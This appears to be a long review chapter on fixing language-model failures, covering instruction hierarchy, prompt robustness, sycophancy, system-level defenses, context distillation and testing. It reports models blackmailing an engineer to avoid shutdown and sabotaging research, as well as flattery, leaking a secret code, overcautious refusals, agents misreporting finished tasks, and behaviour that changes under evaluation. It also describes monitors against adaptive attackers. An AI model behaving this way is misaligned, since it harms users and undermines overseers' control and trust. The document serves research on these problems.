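More of the same training may not fix the remaining failures. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) read the written reasoning of three models to find where each failure began. A model can miss the higher-priority instruction, notice it but prioritize the wrong one, or decide correctly and then write an answer that breaks the rule. In one example of the last kind, the system prompt contained a secret code, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the prompt. The model noted in its reasoning that it mustn't reveal the code, then included it in the pseudocode.

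Failures generally became more common as Kariyappa and Suh inserted more harmless conversation between two conflicting instructions, and the causes changed too. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke formatting rules with nothing inserted, it was mostly because it gave priority to the wrong instruction. After eight extra exchanges, it more often overlooked the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules mostly occurred in writing the final response. A developer would presumably need different training examples for each cause, such as long conversations for a model that overlooks its rules.

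In a simpler test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model's success rate fell from 61.7% when one exchange separated the two instructions to zero when eight did. But when Kariyappa and Suh asked the model whether the instructions conflicted, or whether a finished answer broke the rule, it was almost always right. PairPref, the test with the market-hall coffee, showed a similar gap between recognizing a good answer and writing one.

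### Tolerating changed wording

A model should calculate the same price for a coat whether the user writes "raised by 20 percent" or "marked up by a fifth". An intuitive way to teach this is to train on many wordings of the same task. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested how best to do this with four pretrained checkpoints of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with different kinds of tasks.

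The training strategies differed in which wordings went into each batch, the group of examples used for a single update to the weights. One strategy used a single wording per dataset throughout. The others used many wordings and shuffled them at random, put all wordings of an example in the same batch, or limited each batch to one wording.

Training on many wordings, with only one wording in each batch, gave the most reliable improvement. Scores measure overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Compared with single-wording training, the score on the worst wording rose from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B. The larger models gained much less, and on Llama-3.1-8B several of the many-wording strategies significantly lowered the worst score.

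Training with all wordings together did worse, although it sounds like the best way to teach that they mean the same thing. Different wordings would change 57% to 64% of the weights in opposite directions, and averaging these changes cancels part of each.

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis that builds on the same experiments, Sadrieh (2026) tries to resolve the conflict directly. One method discards the smallest changes to each weight, finds the direction of most of the remaining changes, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose training on three wordings would change a weight by +3, +2 and −1. The ordinary average is +1.3, while the merged change is +2.5. In models whose weights could all be trained, this method and a variant nearly halved how much results on individual examples varied with wording, with little loss of accuracy. They haven't shown the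 same benefit in models trained through adapters.

Choosing a better prompt is only a partial solution. In the thesis, a single wording was rarely the best or worst for every example, and on average 54% of the variation came from the particular combination of wording and example. The wording that works best overall could therefore still do worse than another on many questions.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested two more elaborate methods. PPCL penalizes a model when its output probabilities differ between two wordings of a prompt. CoIN trains the model to have similar activations for prompts that mean the same thing and different ones for prompts that only look alike. Both usually did no better than arranging the batches well. CoIN had the highest average score on Qwen3-8B but on none of the other models.

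CoIN and PPCL each partly achieved what they were trained to do, but not the broader goal behind that training. CoIN scored 0.74 to 0.79 on a measure of how well activations separate prompts by meaning, taken at the words of the answer, where training had applied the penalty. No other method exceeded 0.063 there. At the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, CoIN's advantage shrank to at most 0.03 on the Qwen models and disappeared on the Llama models. PPCL made the Llama models more consistent on data like the training data, but not on new kinds of task.

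With every method, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40% to 57% of performance. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest checkpoint before training, a prompt with four worked examples came close to the results of training. It scored 0.660 on average, compared with 0.634 for training on one wording and 0.673 for the best strategy with many. The other checkpoints needed training far more because they often couldn't follow the required format without it. Most assistants have already learned to follow formats in post-training, so the Qwen3-8B result is probably more relevant to them.

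### How preference data can teach flattery

Training may be part of the cause of sycophancy. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a model trained on their choices will learn to agree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in three datasets of human choices between answers. They scored how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and noted whether the claim deserved endorsement.

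In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. When the answers differed in agreeableness, annotators therefore preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators from five countries, that figure was only about 52%.

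The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, and there is nothing wrong with agreeing with a correct claim. But the preference can still mislead a model in training, because the choices don't show why the agreeable answer was preferred. If most of the users in the data are right, always agreeing gets nearly as much reward as agreeing only when the user is right, and it is easier to learn.

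The choices also depended on who made them. When users made unfounded moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by choosing different annotators or giving more weight to examples where the user needs correcting.

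Many developers now use AI judges in place of some human choices, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested those too. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor flattery, and trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from AI judges. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the judge's instructions emphasized the value than when they suppressed it. With values chosen at random, emphasizing the value sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

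Placing a matching user profile directly before the question had a larger effect, even without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. The two experiments are too different to show which cause matters more, but an assistant with memory would still face some pressure to agree even with better preference data.

### Training against flattery

If human choices carry the problem, one option is to train without them. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than expected. The model answers a true-or-false question 64 times after the user has stated a view. Each time, it also predicts how the other answers will divide. The reward is

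Reward = log(x ÷ y) − D

where x is the share of the group that gave this answer, y is the group's average prediction of that share, and D is the error in the response's own prediction.

Suppose the user insists that the coat costs $210. Of the 64 responses, 70% agree, but all of them predicted that 80% would. D is the same for every response here, so it can be left out. Agreeing then scores log(0.7 ÷ 0.8) = −0.13, and disagreeing scores log(0.3 ÷ 0.2) = 0.41. Training therefore makes disagreement more likely, even though no one supplied the correct price. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, honest answers score higher on average than sycophantic ones. The proof assumes that the responses behave like rational players with beliefs about one another. "Honest" means only that the answer reflects what the model believes, so the method can't correct a model that believes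 the coat costs $210.

After the training change on SmolLM3-3B, the share of answers that flipped when the user stated a view fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Directly rewarding correct answers reduced flips by about the same amount and raised accuracy a little more.

The same training did much less for other models. On Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the flip rate rose by 1 to 3 points, which is small enough to be noise. It fell by 9 points on Phi-3-mini, but the researchers chose that version of the model by hand. In five-turn conversations, all five models held their positions longer after the training, three of them significantly.

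When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the part of the reward for accurate predictions, SmolLM3's accuracy under pressure fell by 29 points and its flip rate rose by 24 points. With the prompt used in training, this version gave the same answer to every question, so it never flipped and would have seemed free of sycophancy by that measure alone. Rewarding only accurate predictions, regardless of the answer itself, worked nearly as well as the full reward. The theory doesn't explain this, and Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the wording of the training prompt may have discouraged agreement by itself.

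Another approach changes as little of the model as possible. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a probe to find the roughly 3% of neurons that best predicted sycophancy in two Gemma-2 models, then trained only those. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the share of answers matching the user's view fell from 91.3% to 50.0% on questions about language technology and from 90.4% to 50.2% on philosophy, but it rose from 50.2% to 79.6% on political questions. The model also became somewhat more accepting of delusional statements.

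Even the improvements are hard to interpret. Each question had one sycophantic answer and one neutral one, so a model that guessed would also score 50%. Changing only a few neurons can still affect behavior broadly, because one neuron can contribute to many kinds of answer.

A careful prompt compares quite well with these changes to training. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote one for their own test, and it reduced sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models they tried. This is a reason not to assume that training works better just because it changes the model more deeply, though it doesn't show that prompting is better, since the tests and models differ.

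### Teaching reasons as well as behavior

Training may carry over better if it explains why an answer is good. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on misconduct much more serious than flattery. In earlier experiments, AI models in fictional workplaces had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three similar scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

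| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in very similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed the assistant declining to do wrong in a situation much like the test, yet misconduct fell by only a third. Adding reasons made the examples several times more effective. The advice data worked with far fewer tokens, even though in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

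The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude first drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no added training.

Another drawback of training on near-copies of the test was that it reduced misbehavior on the test without improving behavior on a broader set of automated checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive it. The model trained on advice did best on the broader checks. A developer who trains on the test may therefore stop seeing a problem that is still mostly there.

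Kutasov and colleagues think the misconduct comes largely from pretraining. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar dramatic scenario the model may behave as AIs do in similar stories from its pretraining data. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

That suggests intervening before the model becomes an assistant. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint, they trained on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well, then added ordinary conversational training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The starting rate is higher than in the table because this model had received much less safety training. Training on documents also taught the constitution's contents better than training on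 the same material rewritten as questions and answers. Lowet and Kurzeja trained their adapters on similar documents but kept the model's own weights frozen.

The improvement survived the reinforcement learning that followed, and conduct kept getting better during it. So later training doesn't always erase what a model learned earlier. But the developer ran that training, and part of it also rewarded good conduct. Fine-tuning by a customer for an unrelated purpose, or by someone trying to remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, would be a much harder test.

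These experiments also don't show that learning reasons would help a model decide when a taste in coffee should give way to an empty wristband. The lessons have limits even for serious misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

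## Do fixes around the model still help once the model improves?

Developers replace their models often, and they usually keep the prompts, editors and checks they built for the old model. A better model should make a fix unnecessary if the fix only makes up for a weakness, but it may make better use of a fix that supplies something the model can't know in advance, such as a shop's own rules.

### Five defenses, before and after training

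Guo and colleagues tested this on the instruction hierarchy. They took GPT-5-Mini and the version they had trained on conflicts between instructions, and tried five defenses on each:

- repeating the higher-priority instruction after the lower-priority text
- explaining the order of priority in the system prompt
- a monitor that rates, from 1 to 5, how confident it is that the answer respects this order
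- a rewriter that edits the answer to respect the order better
- writing four answers and picking the one that respects the order best

In the last three, a second copy of the same model did the monitoring, rewriting or picking.

Before the training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 84.1% of bad instructions on average, and most of the defenses raised that figure. Repetition and the rewriter did so with only a slight loss in science, mathematics and chat quality. The trained version resisted 94.1% with no added defense. When defenses were added to it, a small gain in resistance came with a larger loss of ability, and some defenses reduced both resistance and ability.

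This follows partly from the formula for when editing helps. Suppose a rewriter repairs 30% of bad answers and spoils 3% of good ones. It would raise the original model's share of good answers from 84.1% to 86.3%, but lower the trained model's from 94.1% to 93.0%, because the trained model has fewer bad answers to repair and more good ones to spoil. The trained model's remaining failures are probably also harder to repair, since a rewriter that is a copy of the model may well miss the same conflicts.

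An added instruction may also do harm by changing how the model interprets the request. A reminder of the order of priority adds little if the model already follows it, and may make the model treat compatible instructions as conflicting. For example, if the coat shop's assistant is told twice to show full working, it might wrongly refuse to answer in Spanish. This explanation is a guess, because Guo and colleagues measured the effect but didn't test its cause.

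The monitor was still useful against attackers who adapted. Paid attackers succeeded in 11.7% of assignments (about 31 of 265) against the trained model alone and in 7.1% (about 19 of 268) when it had a monitor. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. An attacking model that trained against the defended system also made slower progress when the monitor was present. This makes sense, because an adapting attacker keeps finding new failures for the monitor to catch. But the test with human attackers counted every flagged answer as a failed attack and didn't count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

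### Prompts and checks that improve with the model

Unlike a reminder, a safety specification tells the model which answers the deployer considers unacceptable. When Guo and colleagues put one in the trained model's system prompt, it nearly eliminated the model's unsafe behavior and left the model about as helpful as before. Given the same specification, the trained model was safer than the original in every category of harm they tested. They found the same improvement whether they wrote a separate specification for each category or one for all of them.

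So the training made reminders about priority less useful and prompts with new content more useful. The trained model will presumably also follow bad content in its system prompt more faithfully, such as a careless rule.

Checks can improve in the same way. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's assessments of its own conversations get better as the models do, because the model that had the conversation also judges it. Since June 2026 these assessments have uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. More capable models still need such checks because they are also more useful to attackers. However, an attacker who has convinced the model that a request is legitimate may also have convinced the judge.

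A better model can make fewer robustness errors in personalization without any fixes around it. In PERG, the larger models had lower robustness errors than the smaller ones, by 55% in the Llama family, 25% in Gemma and 21% in Mistral. Okite and colleagues attribute this to scale, but the larger Llama may also be a later release than the smaller one, since they call it "Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct" in one place.

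The rewriting method Pref-Aligner still helped with the larger Llama. Switching from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3-70B alone removed 11.9 points of robustness error, and adding Pref-Aligner to the smaller model alone removed 2.8. Doing both removed 14.4, almost the sum of the two. Pref-Aligner remained useful partly because the same model does the editing, so a better model also edits better. It cut the breakage rate by about a quarter in the smaller Llama and by four fifths in the larger one.

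This is compatible with the results for GPT-5-Mini, where rewriting stopped helping, because the two fixes act at different points. Pref-Aligner removes a cause of error by keeping the preference out of the input while the model works out its answer. Guo and colleagues' rewriter acts only after the conflicting instructions have had their effect.

Larger models reduce some failures more than others. The 2026 models in PairPref are far more capable than these Llamas, yet even the best handled fewer than one pair in five correctly when writing their own answers. More capable models do make fewer mistakes of the kind PERG tests, where the model has to keep a fact correct while adjusting the presentation. But greater ability may not help much with deciding whether a user's taste for hand-poured coffee should affect the current answer, which is the kind of judgment PairPref tests. PairPref didn't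 compare different sizes of the same model, so it can't show how much size helps with this judgment.

### Training on an editor's corrections

A developer can also use a system-level fix to produce training data. Ji and colleagues did this with Aligner, their small editing model. The main model answers a question, Aligner corrects the answer, and the developer trains the main model on the correction. The main model can then run without the editor.

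The table compares leaving Aligner in place to edit each answer with training the model on Aligner's corrections through imitation, DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate reward model. DPO and RLHF treated the corrected answer as better than the original. The figures are net win rates against the original Alpaca-7B, averaged over two sets of provocative questions.

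| Use of Aligner's corrections | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit every answer | +36.6% | +58.9% |
| Train by imitation | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Train with RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Train with DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |

All four methods made the answers much less harmful, by similar amounts. But imitation kept less than half of the gain in helpfulness, and the other two kinds of training made the model much less helpful than it was before. Ji and colleagues explain that those models became conservative and gave less informative answers. A model can easily become harmless by refusing, and one that learns mainly that corrected answers are more cautious than the originals may become too cautious.

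The losses depended on the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, RLHF on the corrections raised helpfulness by 21.6%, while DPO lowered it by 9.6%.

Repeating the process worked better in another of their experiments. Over three rounds, they corrected a model's current answers and trained it on the corrected answers, which improved both safety and helpfulness. Repeated training on existing preference data improved only helpfulness. Corrections work better because they start from what the model now writes, whereas a fixed dataset gradually stops resembling its answers.

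### Training a prompt into the model

Context distillation does something similar with an instruction. It trains a model to answer as if the instruction were in its input, so the deployer can leave the instruction out. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains that the same model is usually both the "teacher", which receives the prompt, and the "student", which doesn't. It lists safety and alignment prompts as good candidates for distillation, which would otherwise have to stay in the input for as long as the product runs.

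In the older form of the method, the teacher writes answers and the student imitates them. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answer without the prompt. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, then supplies the probabilities it would have given each token with the prompt. Training minimizes the average over these tokens of

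Loss = Σ S(w | x) × log[S(w | x) ÷ T(w | c, x)]

Here c is the prompt, x is the question and the answer so far, and the sum runs over possible next tokens w. S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The student learns from its own text, so it practices correcting its own mistakes.

Suppose the prompt tells the assistant to work out a price before stating it. The student, which doesn't see the prompt, begins its answer about the coat with "$" 70% of the time and with "First" 30% of the time. The teacher, which sees the prompt, begins with "$" 10% of the time and with "First" 90% of the time. The loss for this token is 1.03. After training moves the student to 20% and 80%, the loss is 0.04, and the student usually writes out the steps without being told to.

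Ye and colleagues tested this with prompts for answering medical questions and for classifying harmful posts. They used three models on each task, and in every case the trained student scored higher without the prompt than the untrained model did with it, by 4.3 to 13.6 points. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4% before training, 72.2% when given the prompt, and 76.7% after training, without the prompt.

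The comparison favors training because the student models were trained on questions from the same collections as the test, and the prompted models were not. Some of the gain may therefore come from having trained on similar questions.

### Putting the prompt back

If a model has fully absorbed a prompt, adding the prompt again should change nothing. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same two kinds of task, with four models and a prompt optimized for each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

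| Model and task | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful posts | 74.1 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful posts | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 |
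| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful posts | 66.9 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful posts | 79.3 | 79.9 | 78.5 | 78.2 |

Combining the prompt with training was best in only two of the eight cases, and in the other six it was worse than using the prompt with the untrained model. Training alone beat the prompt alone only once, a far less favorable result for training than Ye and colleagues found. The prompts were optimized for each model, which may have made them harder to beat. Each case has about 500 test questions and a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the 9.5-point drop for Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions is too large to dismiss. Restoring the prompt caused that model to miss 15.7% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

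Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which covers only the answers written without the prompt. Training changes the weights, but the loss doesn't control how the changed model responds when the prompt is added back. Something similar may have happened when Guo and colleagues added reminders to a model they had already trained, by a different method, to respect priorities.

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, called No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term:

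Total loss = Loss + β × D

D measures how much the student's answer with the prompt differs from its answer without it, and β sets how much this difference counts. Training treats the answer without the prompt as fixed, so only the answer with the prompt has to change. Llama-3.2-3B's medical score with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%. Across 14 combinations of model and task, which also included games and mathematics, the share of correct answers that the prompt made wrong fell in 12, and by 7.2 points on average.

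This remedy makes a redundant prompt harmless by making the model respond to it less, which is a mistake if the prompt is still useful. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, a small Qwen model with hints won 86.5% of the time after ordinary distillation, but only 70.1% with the remedy. The remedy raised its win rate without hints by just 1.1 points.

Distillation can also damage other abilities. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on the prompt about harmful posts, it kept its medical accuracy, while the older method left that accuracy about 4 points lower. But when Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions with essentially the same new method, its accuracy on harmful posts fell substantially, though their remedy reduced the loss.

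The deployer also gives up some flexibility. A shop can change a line in its system prompt in a minute, but *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that ordinary context distillation needs a separate training run for each new context, which is too slow for interactive use. Distillation therefore suits a safety policy that applies to every conversation much better than it suits one user's preference for short answers, which may change within a week.

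A prompt that helps one model may also fail to help another. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write notes on what it had learned from solving mathematics problems. The notes helped Qwen3-8B, but adding them to the input of smaller Qwen models could make them worse. The smaller models did improve when Qwen3-8B was given the notes and acted as their teacher.

### A comparison still to be made

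The most useful experiment would test one model on one failure with neither fix, each fix alone, and both, all on the same budget. Each existing experiment lacks part of this design. Wang and colleagues tested all four conditions, but they trained the model to reproduce the effect of the prompt, so the two fixes supplied the same information, which is probably the least favorable case for combining them. Okite and colleagues also reported four conditions for Llama, but they used a larger model instead of one trained to be robust. Ji and colleagues compared editing answers with training on the edits, but did not report what happens when Aligner edits the answers of a model already trained on its corrections.

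For failures that come from knowing the user's preferences, a developer could fine-tune Llama-3-8B on examples with both relevant and irrelevant preferences, then run it on PERG with and without Pref-Aligner. Equal budgets would be hard to define, because the developer pays for training once but for Pref-Aligner's extra call on every question. For a fair test, the developer would have to state how many questions the assistant will answer and write the untrained model's prompt with as much care as the training data, since a weak prompt would make training look better than it is.

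## What does each fix cost, and how can you tell that it worked?

Fixes require training or extra work on every request, and a deployer has to retest or rebuild most of them whenever the underlying model changes.

| Fix | On every request | At the start | At each change of model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | Extra tokens to read | Writing and testing | Retest, perhaps rewrite | Text only |
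| Filter on memories | One short model call | A prompt or a trained filter | Retest | Text and the memory store |
| Rewriting layer | A second answer, and a wait for the first | A prompt or a trained editor | Retest, perhaps with a stronger editor | Text only |
| Classifier | From under 2% to over 20% more computation | Examples and a threshold | Retest; retrain a probe | Text, or activations for a probe |
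| Steering or adapter | Very little | A search or a short training run | Start again | Weights |
| Longer reasoning | More tokens and a longer wait | Nothing, if the model already reasons | Retest | A setting |
| Training | Usually nothing | Data, computation and testing | Train again | Weights, or a provider's training service |

The comparison should also include the cost of over-refusal, even though it isn't billed. Both kinds of fix can cause over-refusal. The adapters, for example, raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. Suppose a check wrongly refuses one customer request in 200, and each refusal then takes up 50 cents of a human agent's time. This adds a quarter of a cent per request, which may be more than the check costs to run.

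The resources needed for initial training depend heavily on the size of the model. Ji and colleagues estimate that training a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO takes 11.25 times the resources of training their 7-billion-parameter editor, and that RLHF takes 22.5 times. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratios are 1.125 and 2.25, so they grow in proportion to model size. The estimates leave out the compute needed to run the editor on every answer.

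### When training pays for itself

Call any system-level fix that runs on each request a wrapper. If the wrapper costs c per request, and a training run that works equally well costs C, then the two cost the same after N requests, where

N = C ÷ c

These prices are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $7 per million it writes. A rewriting layer that reads 600 tokens and writes 200 then costs $0.0006 + $0.0014 = $0.002 per request. If training costs $40,000, including data and testing, it breaks even with the layer after 20 million requests. That takes 200 days at 100,000 requests a day, or about 55 years at 1,000 a day.

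A short instruction that adds 60 tokens to the system prompt costs $0.00006 per request, so training would break even only after about 667 million requests. Replacing such an instruction with training is therefore unlikely to save money, and makes sense only if the deployer expects training to work better.

All this assumes that the underlying model stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year, each with new post-training. If a shop goes through k models, it has to pay for training k times. It also has to retest the wrapper on each model, at a cost of W, so the break-even point becomes

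N = k(C − W) ÷ c

Let W be $4,000. With 100,000 requests a day, the rewriting layer costs $73,000 a year to run, and the totals are:

| | One model all year | Five models in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting layer | $77,000 | $93,000 |
| Training | $40,000 | $200,000 |

So training costs about half as much as the wrapper if the model lasts all year, and more than twice as much if the shop has to repeat it for four new models. A company that rents a fixed version can often keep it longer than each version of GPT-4o lasted in ChatGPT, at least until the provider retires it. A developer that does new post-training anyway can reuse its examples and tests. If each later run costs $10,000 instead of $40,000, training all five models costs $80,000 in total, less than the wrapper.

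The deployer can also run the wrapper only where it is likely to help. If one request in ten involves both a calculation and a stored preference, and the system can identify those requests at negligible cost, the average cost of rewriting falls to $0.0002 per request and the break-even point rises to 200 million requests. Training may also add to the cost of each request. A model that has learned to write out its working might produce 100 more tokens per answer, at a cost of $0.0007. Compared with rewriting every request, training would then save only $0.0013 per request and break even after about 31 million requests.

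The two fixes will rarely work equally well, so it makes more sense to compare their cost per failure prevented. Suppose the rewriting layer prevents a net one failure in every 50 requests, and the training prevents one in 200. Leaving out retesting, the rewriting layer costs 10 cents per failure prevented. Training costs 22 cents if the model lasts a year, even though it is cheaper per request.

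### Speed: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The time a fix takes can matter more than its price. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night and began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

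The prompt edit was therefore in place at least a day before the rollback finished. OpenAI made it to reduce much of the harm quickly. The episode is good evidence that a prompt can be changed quickly, but not that this edit worked, because OpenAI's account includes no measurement of its effect. The rollback was also unusually quick for a model change, since OpenAI already had the earlier version and didn't need to train anything. On May 2 it was still working out what had gone wrong and how to make longer-term improvements. A developer without a well-behaved earlier version would have had to rely on the prompt while doing that work.

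The cause lay in training, where OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Three days earlier, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Stored memories also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that they do so in general.

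OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results.

The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so a model that had learned to do this through flattery would also do well in the trial. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and block a launch over bad behavior even when user trials look good.

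### Testing a fix

A useful test has to measure something other than what the developer tuned. Suppose the coat shop wants to know whether a rewriting layer protects its answers from customers' stored preferences. It could proceed like this:

1. Collect questions with answers that someone can check, and write the grading instructions before seeing any results.
2. Run every question without a stored preference and again with one, then repeat both runs with the rewriting layer switched on.
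3. Compare the answers question by question, and count repairs and new errors separately.
4. Score how useful the answers are, and count refusals of harmless requests, including some that resemble forbidden ones.
5. Repeat each run several times.
6. Try the finished system on kinds of failure that nobody used while tuning it.

The run with the rewriting layer but no preference is worth including because it is the only one that shows whether the layer harms customers who have no stored preferences, and there may be many of them.

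Counting repairs and new errors separately matters because very different fixes can have the same net effect. One that repairs 32 answers and spoils 2 gains 30, and so does one that repairs 60 and spoils 30. Customers who used to get correct answers will notice the second fix much more. The counts also give a simple check against luck. With r repairs and e new errors,

z = (r − e) ÷ √(r + e)

If the fix made no real difference, z would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. For 60 repairs and 30 new errors, z is 3.2, so the improvement is probably real. For 18 repairs and 12 new errors, z is 1.1, so the improvement could easily be chance.

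Refusals need a separate count because a safety score can leave them out. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, excludes from its score the cases where an agent couldn't do harmless work or refused to. An agent that refuses often is therefore scored on fewer tasks, and a high score doesn't mean that it is useful. A shop could make the same mistake by calculating accuracy only over the questions its assistant agreed to answer.

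Testing each question once isn't enough, because a model can answer it correctly one time and wrongly the next. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) introduces Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which tests whether an agent can complete a task twenty times in a row. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of doing that. ThinkingBox also grades the records an agent leaves behind instead of its messages. For an assistant that buys coats, this would mean checking the shop's order records, because the assistant may report a purchase that never went through.

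The last step checks whether the fix works beyond the examples used to build it. A shop that tuned its editor on preferences for short answers should also test it on preferences for worked examples, and then on a different disturbance, such as a customer who insists on the wrong total. Many published defenses of both kinds weakened when testers adapted their attacks to them, so a good score on a fixed set of attacks should be treated as an upper estimate of the protection.

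### An average that hides a loss

Even a careful test can give the wrong impression if the shop looks only at the total. In this invented example, it adds a reminder to its system prompt and tests it on 1,000 questions:

| Customers | Questions | Correct before | Repaired | Newly wrong | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in English | 900 | 765 (85%) | 72 | 18 | 819 (91%) |
| Writing in Hindi | 100 | 80 (80%) | 4 | 14 | 70 (70%) |
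| All | 1,000 | 845 (84.5%) | 76 | 32 | 889 (88.9%) |

Accuracy rises by 4.4 points overall but falls by 10 points for customers who write in Hindi. They ask a tenth of the questions, so their loss lowers the overall figure by only 1 point. With 4 repairs and 14 new errors, z is −2.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a shop that checks 20 groups should expect about one of them to have a z beyond ±2 by chance, so it should confirm the loss on new questions before acting. If the loss is real, the shop could use the reminder only in English conversations, which is easy with a system prompt and much harder with a trained model.

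Published averages can hide losses in the same way. Ji and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter editor made 11 models' answers to one set of provocative questions more helpful by an average of 16.1%, measured as wins minus losses. But it made the answers of three models less helpful, including Llama-2-70B-Chat, which lost 6.6%. Claude 2 gained 69.4%, and without it the average is 10.8%.

### Why a test may not predict real use

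A model may also behave differently in tests than with customers. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, an OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) gave agents long tasks in which a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle came up, and the agent had to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in these tests than when they faced comparable decisions in production. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

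The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. To find out whether such guesses matter, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

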